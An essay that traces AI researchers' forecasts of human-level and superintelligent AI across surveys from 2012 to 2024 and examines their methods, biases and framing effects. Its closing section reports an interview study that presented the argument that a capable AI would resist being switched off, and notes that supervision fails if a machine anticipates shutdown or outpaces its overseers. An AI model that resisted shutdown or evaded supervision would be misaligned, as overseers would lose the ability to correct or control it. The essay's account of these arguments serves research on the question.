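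The low response rates were a bigger worry. Sceptics may have ignored the invitation because it mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades and had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to take part because "any discussion of imminent super–intelligence is misguided". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal email, and three then responded. The two most-cited authors among them expected HLMI earlier than their group's median. This didn't support the idea that non-respondents were more sceptical, but two people are too few to settle the matter.

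### From *Superintelligence* to Asilomar

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) used these surveys for its section on timelines, though Bostrom expected human-level AI to take longer than they suggested. The book's main argument did not depend on them. Like Wiener, Bostrom worried about machines with badly specified goals, and he thought that finding a way to make far more intelligent machines safe might take a long time.

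The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) also expressed concern about AI while predicting that HLMI would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect. It argued that safety research should begin anyway, because making smarter-than-human AI go well would require several decades of research and coordination.

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and company leaders to Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI. Many of them, along with thousands of others, signed an open letter supporting research to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for grants. In an informal poll at the meeting, the median AI researcher thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2045, but some thought it would take hundreds of years.

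In January 2017 the institute held its second conference, at Asilomar. Participants voted on a list of principles, and the institute kept the 23 with at least 90% support. One was that, without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Others were that systems able to improve themselves need strict safety and control measures, and that superintelligence should serve all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. Horvitz and Selman's AAAI panel, which had met at Asilomar eight years earlier, had wanted to reassure the public about the same possibilities.

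The two conferences are poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed, since the Future of Life Institute chose the guests and exists largely because its founders worry about such risks. Selman's account is better evidence, because he had chaired the reassuring panel. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, he recalled that the panel had seen no urgent need for action and had thought the warnings from outside the field alarmist. He then reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers.

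His explanation was mostly technical. After more than fifty years, computers were finally starting to see and hear, so researchers could connect decades of work on planning and reasoning to the real world. Neural networks had succeeded once they had far more data and computing power, an advance Selman admitted the field had not predicted. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing on a scale new to AI. So some of the comfort of 2009 had come from slow progress, and it went away when progress sped up.

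Selman saw no agreement on what to do about it. The biologists of 1975 had faced immediate risks from particular experiments that they could contain or ban. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but could hardly restrict the underlying techniques, such as face recognition, which already existed. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, either as provable limits on what a system can do or as separate programs that monitor it.

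### What "more than 25 years" meant

Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel and now ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had relied on the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long records of important work. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would be achieved. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose "never".

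Etzioni announced the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Of the fellows who replied, 92.5% said either more than 25 years or "never".

Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was alarmed to be counted as unworried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objecting that the survey had no question about threats. Etzioni had asked when the fellows expected superintelligence and inferred from their answers how worried they were. That inference was wrong about Russell and would have been wrong about Bostrom, who was also worried despite expecting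 a long wait.

They added that his numbers were what one would expect from Müller and Bostrom's. If the most-cited authors gave HLMI only a 50% chance by 2050, then most experts asked in 2016 about a much more capable machine would say it was more than 25 years away. Their argument holds for the dates, but the 25% who said "never" are harder to compare, because Müller and Bostrom had asked respondents to estimate the chances of superintelligence on the assumption that HLMI would exist.

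Etzioni's reading, that a distant danger is not a threat, makes some sense to anyone who agrees with Ng that it is too early to work on the problem. Dafoe and Russell replied that by the same logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that eminent scientists can be badly wrong about what is far off, though one case can't establish how often they are.

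Their main objection is decisive against the headline, because a fellow who was terrified of superintelligence arriving in 2060 would have ticked the same box as one who thought the idea harmless.

Dafoe and Russell also overreached a little when they suggested that Etzioni could just as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. For a fellow who thought it only likely, some time after 2041, the closest available answer was "more than 25 years".

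Dafoe and Russell drew their evidence of expert concern from the most-cited AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey. More than half of the 29 who replied had given at least a 15% chance that the effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or extremely bad. This directly answers the question Etzioni's headline raised, but the sample is small, and "on balance bad" covers much milder results than extinction.

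In November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended his survey as unique data but did not return to the inference that superintelligence poses no threat because it is far off. Nobody in the exchange had asked the fellows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe.

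### Experts, non-experts and the surveys of 2017 to 2019

Studies had estimated that automation threatened around half of all current jobs, and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh wanted to know whether specialists agreed. In early 2017 he surveyed 200 AI experts, 101 robotics experts and 548 non-experts, using Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. According to AI Impacts, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among non-experts. For a 90% chance, the medians were 2109 among AI experts, 2118 among robotics experts and 2060 among non-experts.

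*Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2018) found the same caution among experts about particular jobs. The gap was widest for economists. CIO's *Public fear of AI job disruption outstrips expert opinion* reported that 12% of the experts expected machines to take over that occupation within a couple of decades, compared with 39% of the non-experts. The experts may have been more cautious because they were more aware of the obstacles. But Selman admitted that AI had moved faster than specialists expected in the years just before the survey, so the experts' forecasts were not obviously more reliable.

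Walsh's AI experts also gave later dates than Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors had given four years earlier, even though both surveys used the same definition and AI had progressed rapidly in between. The 50% date was 2061 rather than 2050, and the 10% date was 2035 rather than 2024. Walsh asked different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone had changed their mind, but other surveys of the period gave similar or later dates. In the 2016 ESPAI, the 50% date for HLMI, a much more demanding standard, was 2061. In a 2018 survey of 164 conference participants, which AI Impacts lists under the name Gruetzemacher, the date for human-level AI was 2074.

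The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* was a better test of whether opinions were changing. Zhang and her colleagues wrote to all 2,652 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2018, and received 524 responses, of which they could use 296 for the forecasts. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Reanalysing the 2016 ESPAI answers by the same method gave 2058, so the forecast had barely changed.

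The stability is a bit odd, because the 2019 target was easier, with up to a tenth of tasks left out. Either researchers had become slightly more pessimistic or they paid little attention to the definition. Zhang and her colleagues also re-surveyed people who had answered in 2016, using the original, stricter wording. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could easily be chance.

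Respondents were fairly hopeful about the result. The median researcher gave human-level or high-level machine intelligence a 20% chance of being extremely good for humanity in the long run, 27% of being good on balance, 10% of being bad on balance and 2% of being extremely bad, for example by causing human extinction. The 2% is a median and can't be compared with the 8% average from the most-cited authors in 2013, so it doesn't show that fear had faded.

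The forecast date for human-level AI stayed the same, but the 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 specific milestones. They expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034 instead of 2059, and to do well in the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates, 29 years sooner. The 2019 question was also stricter, since somebody had to achieve the milestone publicly, not just be able to.

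Zhang and her colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between individual respondents' forecasts for the milestones and their forecasts for human-level machine intelligence. One would expect people who think AI will soon write novels and prove theorems to also expect human-level AI sooner. The lack of correlation suggests that many respondents did not base their forecasts for human-level AI on their forecasts for the milestones.

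## 2016 to 2024: the four AI Impacts surveys and how their timelines are computed

AI Impacts asked researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, so its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is probably the best record of how expert timelines have changed. The estimated year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 50% chance of existing was 2061 in the first survey, about 2060 in the second, 2047 in the third, fourteen months later, and 2042 in the fourth. But the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) in the same surveys has never been earlier than 2098.

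### Who receives the questions

AI Impacts surveys people who recently published at leading AI venues. Its team collects their names, searches for their email addresses and writes to them individually. Before 2023, the venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022, only a random half of the authors received an invitation, because a different survey team had the other half. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences and a journal, and collected 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked.

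AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also tested whether payment would raise the response rate, offering it to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and not to another 1,003. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered everyone $50 for the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes. This included the researchers first asked to take part unpaid. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risks.

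Each person sees only a randomly assigned part of the questionnaire. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers on HLMI and a separate group of 774 gave them on FAOL. Random assignment lets the team compare wordings fairly, but nobody gave both dates, so the team can't check whether any individual researcher's answers contradict each other.

AI Impacts didn't publish the results of its December 2024 survey until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023 and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts' own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, so its claim that the 2024 survey was the largest of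 AI researchers at the time can't be right.

### Two definitions and eight dates

In the HLMI question, machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The FAOL question applies the same test to occupations. Respondents first read when a single occupation counts as fully automatable, and FAOL is reached when "all occupations are fully automatable".

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | Wait for HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap between the dates |
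|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 37 years | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 56 years |

Other reports give slightly different years. For HLMI in the 2022 survey, Portfolio gives 2059, while Grace and colleagues give 2060 in one place and "37 years" in another, which is 2059 if counted from 2022. The survey ran from June to August, so a wait of 37 years and a few months could end in either year, and rounding presumably explains the difference. For FAOL in 2023, Adamczewski got 2110 rather than 2116 when he ran the original method through his own code. Neither difference matters much, but both show that timelines are not precise to the last digit.

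The HLMI date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, and because eight years also passed, the remaining wait fell by 27 years. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, which included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues tested the drop in the half of the sample that named years for given probabilities, and found that chance almost certainly could not explain it (p = 0.0001 for HLMI, 0.0052 for FAOL). The new venues don't explain it either, since the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave answers much like everyone else's. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved far less, from 2029 to 2027.

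The forecast date for FAOL has been less stable than the date for HLMI. Between 2016 and 2022 the FAOL date moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. Anyone who followed only FAOL would have concluded in 2022 that researchers were losing confidence.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. In 2023, about 200 of the 2,752 people who answered such questions gave at least one set in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible, and the team threw those sets out. The team then fits a curve to each person's three points and averages the curves to get a forecast.

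The curve comes from the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided distributions that start at zero and trail off to the right. Two numbers fix its form, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, which here is in years. The density at *t* years is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*). When the shape is 2, the probability that the event has happened by year *t* is

F(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*) × e^(−*t*/*θ*).

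The team chooses the shape and scale that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the person's three probabilities, and respondents never see the fitted curve.

In an example with three invented researchers, Anna gives HLMI a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 24 and 90% within 56. Ben expects it a little later, and Carla thinks it is centuries away. A shape parameter of 2 happens to fit all three sets of answers to within about one percentage point, so only the scale parameters differ.

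| Researcher | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Scale *θ* | Chance by year 30 | Chance by year 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 years | 24 years | 56 years | 14.3 | 62% | 79% |
| Ben | 10 years | 30 years | 70 years | 17.9 | 50% | 68% |
| Carla | 100 years | 300 years | 700 years | 178.8 | 1% | 2% |
| Average | | | | | 38% | 50% |

Their 50% dates are 24, 30 and 300 years away, so the median is Ben's 30. But in year 30 the average of the three probabilities is 38%. Carla's probability stays close to zero for decades, so the average doesn't reach 50% until year 42, when Anna's and Ben's probabilities average about 74%. Two of the three expected HLMI to be more likely than not well before then.

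Averaging probabilities limits how far one extreme answer can move the group's 50% date. If Carla had said 3,000 years instead of 300, that date would move from year 42 to year 43, while the plain average of the three 50% dates would jump from 118 years to 1,018. But one extreme answer can greatly delay the group's 90% date. Anna and Ben are both 90% sure within 70 years, but the average doesn't reach 90% until about year 436, because by then any further rise depends on Carla. The real HLMI curve has a long tail for a similar reason, so the tail doesn't necessarily reflect what the typical researcher thinks.

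### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski criticized this procedure in 2024, using the 2023 data. He objected, among other things, that a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points, and tends to fit two of them well and the third poorly. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve put it at 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

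He then replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed. He writes that he still doesn't fully understand why. Much of the reason is probably that most of the individual gamma fits were acceptable. So the gamma distribution is hard to defend, but using it seems to have made little difference to the combined forecast.

The choice between mean and median matters more. Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability in each year. For Anna, Ben and Carla, this gives Ben's curve, with a 50% chance by year 30 and 90% by year 70, however low Carla's probabilities are. In the real data, the median curve starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so its probability is concentrated in fewer years. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and his doubt is justified. A sceptical minority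 can hold the mean curve down for centuries but is ignored by the median, and no fact about the respondents determines which treatment is better.

His most consequential change was to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. The combined curve gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He pooled them because people quote the two dates selectively. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six of these gave only HLMI, the earlier date, and one gave both.

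The complaint about selective quoting is fair. Pooling the answers to get 2073 is more doubtful, because the two groups answered different questions and gave very different answers, so the year depends on how they are weighted. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines two ways of asking about years and probabilities, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle should also object to 2047. That is true, but it seems to weaken the case for 2047 more than it supports 2073.

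He also wanted readers to see how much the experts disagree. The narrow band around the curve in the published charts shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. On the pooled question, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%.

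### Why tasks come decades before occupations

If occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet the forecasts put FAOL 69 years later. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio they still couldn't explain it after the 2024 survey. They do point to differences between the two sets of questions.

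Different assumptions about disruption are probably not the main cause of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Only respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the others may have allowed for wars and collapses. But among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. For disruption alone to explain that difference, researchers would have to expect it to halt AI research within two decades in more than nine out of ten of the cases where the research would otherwise have succeeded. Nothing else in their answers suggests that they do.

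The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it. They therefore had a specific, hard-to-automate occupation in mind when they reached the FAOL question, whereas the HLMI group may have pictured tasks in general. Everyone in the FAOL group answered the questions in this order, so the existing data cannot separate the effect of the order from that of the definition. A future survey could easily test this by asking half of the FAOL group for a FAOL date without the earlier questions.

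Some respondents may also read "every task" as every task one could set a computer, and "all occupations" as including jobs such as plumbing and nursing. This would be a misreading, but there is some hint of it in the answers. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that the FAOL answers split into two clusters, one with probabilities near zero and the other near 100%, while the HLMI answers did not. Two readings of the FAOL question would produce this split, but so would disagreement about robots.

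Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level ability since they started working in it. If progress continued at those rates, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24-year estimate for HLMI (2047) than to the 93-year estimate for FAOL (2116). It contrasts sharply with what Robin Hanson heard a decade earlier from a handful of specialists, nearly all of whom had seen less than a tenth of the distance covered in twenty years. But HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level, not just the median one, so the 19-year figure is stronger evidence against 2116 than for 2047.

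### Years or probabilities

The other framing effect is smaller but stranger, because both groups of respondents were forecasting the same event. When Grace and colleagues combined only the curves of people who had named years for set probabilities, they got a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years. The combined curve for people who had given probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years reached 50% at 34 years. If AI Impacts had used only one of these formats, the famous date would have been 2040 with the first or 2057 with the second.

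A computer assigned the question formats at random, and asking about fixed years gave later forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so chance can't explain the difference. The gamma curves don't explain it either, because the raw medians also differ by a factor of two. The team recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years and discarded only about 3% of all answers as incomplete. That is far too few to halve a forecast, even if sceptics dropped out rather than name a year.

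The two ways of asking also produce different forecasts for ordinary jobs, so vagueness about what HLMI means isn't the cause either. In Adamczewski's analysis, the median view among people who gave probabilities for set years was a 50% chance of automating the retail salesperson by 2043. That forecast is later than about 85% of the forecasts from people who named years.

The remaining explanation may be some kind of anchoring, in which people adjust their answers to the numbers in front of them, though this is a guess. A person who sees "40 years" on the form may treat it as a moderately distant date and give it a moderate probability. A person who has to supply a year for "90%" may choose a round number such as 50 because it already feels far away. One could check this by varying the years on the form for the same question. The AI Impacts surveys do use two limits, 40 years for the HLMI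 question and 50 for the others, because the team kept a mistake from an early survey so that results would remain comparable. But these limits can't be used to test for anchoring, since they belong to different questions.

These effects cast more doubt on the dates than on the trend. A researcher whose 50% date can be twice as far away when the format of the question changes does not have a firm date in mind, and Adamczewski mentions that purists might call expert opinion undefined here. But the forecasts still shortened between 2022 and 2023, since even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the 2022 survey's combined forecast of 37 years.

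### What happens after HLMI

The surveys cover superintelligence only in questions about what happens after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three such questions, so about 300 people answered each one in 2023.

The first version sets out an argument close to the one I. J. Good made in 1965. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. AI Impacts reports that 9% of respondents thought it "quite likely" that the argument is broadly correct, 20% "likely", 24% an even chance, 24% "unlikely" and 23% "quite unlikely". The median answer was an even chance, as in 2016 and 2022, but more respondents thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to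 be correct (47%) than likely or quite likely (29%).

A second group estimated how likely machine intelligence is to make global technological improvement dramatically faster, for example tenfold. The median estimate was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years, so most researchers expect this acceleration eventually but doubt that it will be sudden.

The third group estimated the chance of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions", with medians of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. In 2016 the thirty-year figure was 50%. The full question defines "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", a detail that summaries usually drop. HLMI is cheaper than human labour by definition. If the cost of computing kept falling for thirty years, machines could become vastly cheaper than people without becoming more capable, and a respondent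 who read the wording carefully would have to count that. The 60% is therefore a generous estimate of how likely these researchers think superintelligence is.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents in 2012 and 2013 gave medians of 10% and 75% for the same two periods. The lower ESPAI figure for thirty years is close to those from their most-cited authors (50%) and Greek researchers (55%), but well below the 90% from participants at the AGI conferences. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI only had to match a typical person in most professions, while ESPAI's already beats human workers at every task. ESPAI's HLMI therefore has less left to improve before it far surpasses everyone, so one would expect higher percentages from ESPAI. But ESPAI also requires it to surpass humans in all professions, where Müller and Bostrom required only most, and this should lower the percentages. Because these two differences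 have opposite effects, similar percentages don't establish that the two sets of experts agreed.

As a very rough estimate, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, followed by a 60% chance of vastly better machines within thirty years, implies at least a 30% chance of such machines by 2077. The same calculation for Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors gave 25% by 2080. Both calculations multiply medians that may come from different people, and both assume that an early HLMI is as likely to lead to superintelligence as a late one.

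### The people who did not reply

In 2023, 85% of the researchers with working addresses did not take part. Critics have suspected that those who did were disproportionately worried about AI. Grace, who leads the surveys and so has an interest in defending them, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methodology, posted in October 2025.

Part of her reply is that the response rate was normal. An analysis of 199 surveys from 2003 found a median response rate of 26%, but based on that analysis she expected only about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. O'Donovan and colleagues recruited in a similar way for a large survey of AI researchers in 2025 and got 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did its job competently, but not that the researchers who didn't respond think the same way as those who did, because a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

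Her evidence about people who saw the questions is much better, because any sceptics who quit in disgust would appear in the dropout figures. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything, and 95% of the rest reached the end. Even if the 5% who didn't finish had all been the least worried people in the sample, the medians for risk would not have changed. The 2022 survey is more exposed to this bias, since only 73% of its respondents finished.

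Grace has only indirect evidence about people who never opened the survey. The invitation was vague, but it named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients who recognised AI Impacts could guess that risk would come up. She concedes that AI safety researchers are probably keener to take part. Her best test leaves them out by looking only at respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole group, so people already worried about AI risk can't be producing that median.

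That settles, or nearly settles, the matter for the median on risk, but it doesn't test the dates, because a person could be indifferent to the dangers of AI and still answer the survey out of excitement about its progress. For timelines, the main evidence is a comparison of 369 respondents with 589 people who did not reply, using public information. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Most such traits were not significantly related to people's answers about when HLMI would arrive or what its overall outcome would be.

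Geography was the exception. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and people in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to reply. They gave about 39% of the HLMI answers where the region is known. Had they replied at the average rate, their share would have been roughly 46%, and the combined date would have been less than a year earlier. If the other traits matter as little as they seem to, non-response has distorted the 2023 timeline far less than the wording has.

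The 2024 survey has more room for error, with a response rate of 10%. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Payments and reminders can't fix this, since researchers who have stopped publishing there are never invited and so aren't counted even as refusals.

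## 2016 to 2025: how much AI researchers have thought about the outcome

ESPAI respondents also report how much thought they have given to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive and to what smarter-than-human machines would do to society. In 2023, 7.6% answered "a great deal" for timing and 10.3% for social impacts. Some of the remaining respondents had also given these questions more than minimal thought.

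### What researchers say about their own thinking

Respondents choose from five answers, each with an example. The examples below are from AI Impacts' account of the question on social impacts. The percentages are from the question on timing in the first survey, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

| Answer | Example on the form | Thought about timing, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this." | 6% |
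| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" | 27% |
| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" | 28% |
| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" | 31% |
| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" | 8% |

In 2016, 39% of the researchers surveyed said they had thought about the timing "a lot" or "a great deal", and 33% said they had thought about it little or very little. The share choosing the top answer was almost the same in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out by then. This may be partly because new researchers kept entering the field.

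Grace and colleagues compared 1,113 people in the 2023 survey who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about social impacts with 621 who had thought "a little" or "very little". These groups made up at least 40% and 22% of all respondents. The 10.3% figure therefore excludes roughly another 30% who said they had thought enough to have their own views.

However, a researcher who has casually argued about superintelligence a few times could honestly answer "a lot". Even the top answer requires only an interest, whereas the scale in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 poll at Oxford included sustained study. Respondents also rate themselves, and the survey doesn't test whether they know any of the arguments.

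### A considered view or a quick guess

AI Impacts' best answer to the charge of bias was that respondents who had thought little or very little about social impacts gave the same median probability of an extinction-level outcome, 5%, as everyone else. But those respondents said they had at most discussed the subject a few times, so it isn't obvious why their estimates should count for much.

Respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. That counts against the suspicion that people write "5%" because they aren't used to very small probabilities and really mean something like one in a million. If they did, those with more practice should have given lower numbers. But Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about AI risk because they are already concerned, so the 9% doesn't show that thinking about the subject makes anyone more worried.

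The size of this difference is also uncertain, because two tables in their paper contradict each other. One reports that 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The other gives a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The tables also differ on whether people who had thought more were more or less likely to expect an extremely good outcome. The comparison of 9% with 5% doesn't depend on either table, because it comes from separate questions directly about extinction.

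Some evidence suggests that the 5% is a real opinion. AI Impacts tested its questions on people who talked aloud as they answered, which should have caught the worst misunderstandings. In 2023, the median answers to four differently worded questions about extinction-level outcomes were either 5% or 10%, and the median was the same for researchers in universities as for those in companies.

But people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. In 2023, about 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%, so about a fifth gave answers from 5% to just under 10%. A median in that range can stay at 5% for years and then jump. Portfolio reports that the median for the general extinction question was 10% in the December 2024 survey, double the 2023 figure. Some researchers probably became more worried, but a doubling of the median doesn't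 mean the typical researcher became twice as worried.

Wording can also greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the experimenters asked, and they were much lower when people first saw the odds of some very unlikely events. AI researchers are better trained in mathematics, so the effect on them may be smaller, but the AI Impacts surveys don't measure it.

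The timelines from the first survey give more direct evidence that respondents were guessing. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the raw median chance of arrival within twenty years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, an even wider gap than in 2023. Respondents also seemed not to know how much they disagreed. Their forecasts varied widely, yet more than half thought their views on when HLMI would arrive differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's. By 2023 that share had fallen to 44%.

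In 2016, AI researchers' forecasts about their own occupation were inconsistent with their forecasts for HLMI. The median respondent asked to name years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 40 years, while those asked about particular jobs gave an even chance of automating AI researchers within 50 years. HLMI can do every task, including AI research, so it can't arrive before AI research can be automated. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. In 2023, when respondents were asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by science, with 77.

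AI researchers may be right that their work is unusually hard to automate. But their job matters most for I. J. Good's argument, since machines that can do AI research can improve themselves. Anyone who had worked through that argument would want a careful estimate of when this job could be automated. In 2023, respondents skipped the question asking for that year more often than any other, although 90% of those who saw it answered.

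The exact probability is therefore probably a guess, but researchers do seem unwilling to rule out disaster. AI Impacts similarly argues that even a rough 5% from thousands of researchers contradicts the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. It also argues that policymakers act on some guess about the future whether they admit it or not, and that researchers' guesses are often better than unstated ones. Both arguments hold even if the respondents did not think hard about their answers. They justify investigating the danger, which AI Impacts recommends over acting on the exact numbers.

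### Important, but less valuable to work on now

Survey respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine may deliver what people ask for rather than what they want. In 2016, 70% called this at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable.

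By 2023, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39% in 2016. A majority thought it harder than other problems, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on. This is close to Andrew Ng's position that the worry is premature, though Ng made light of the problem and most respondents did not. Researchers can hold this view for years without anyone examining the endpoint, because each year other work is more pressing. If the problem is as hard as most respondents think, that is a reason to start earlier.

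In 2023, 55% of researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2016, 74 respondents described the misunderstandings they considered most important. The most common complaint, from 13 of them, was that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress. Ten said that people overestimate the state of the art in other ways, and eleven objected to the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them. Only two said that people overestimate the distance to strong AI. Several of these complaints are about timing, and someone can be wrong about when superintelligence will arrive without being wrong about what it would do.

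### Whether researchers know the arguments

In 2022, Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers to find out whether they had heard the main arguments about AI risk or had answers to them, which tick-box surveys can't show. Most of the researchers had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. Gates asked each of them about the long-term future of AI and then presented two arguments. The first was that people may be unable to specify what they want precisely enough for a very capable system. The second was that such a system would have reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't then finish its task.

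Shermohammed and Gates analysed the conversations in *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (2023). About three quarters of the researchers thought people would eventually build AGI, though some expected it to take more than two centuries. Most (76%) had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. The researchers were split on whether each of the two arguments was valid. Those who rejected them often assumed that developers would design the system sensibly or that people would supervise it.

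These are reasonable first replies, and the literature on AI safety has discussed both at length. Supervision, for instance, is of limited use if the machine understands that its supervisors may switch it off or, as Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, if it acts faster than they can follow. A researcher who has never heard of alignment is unlikely to have prepared answers to these objections.

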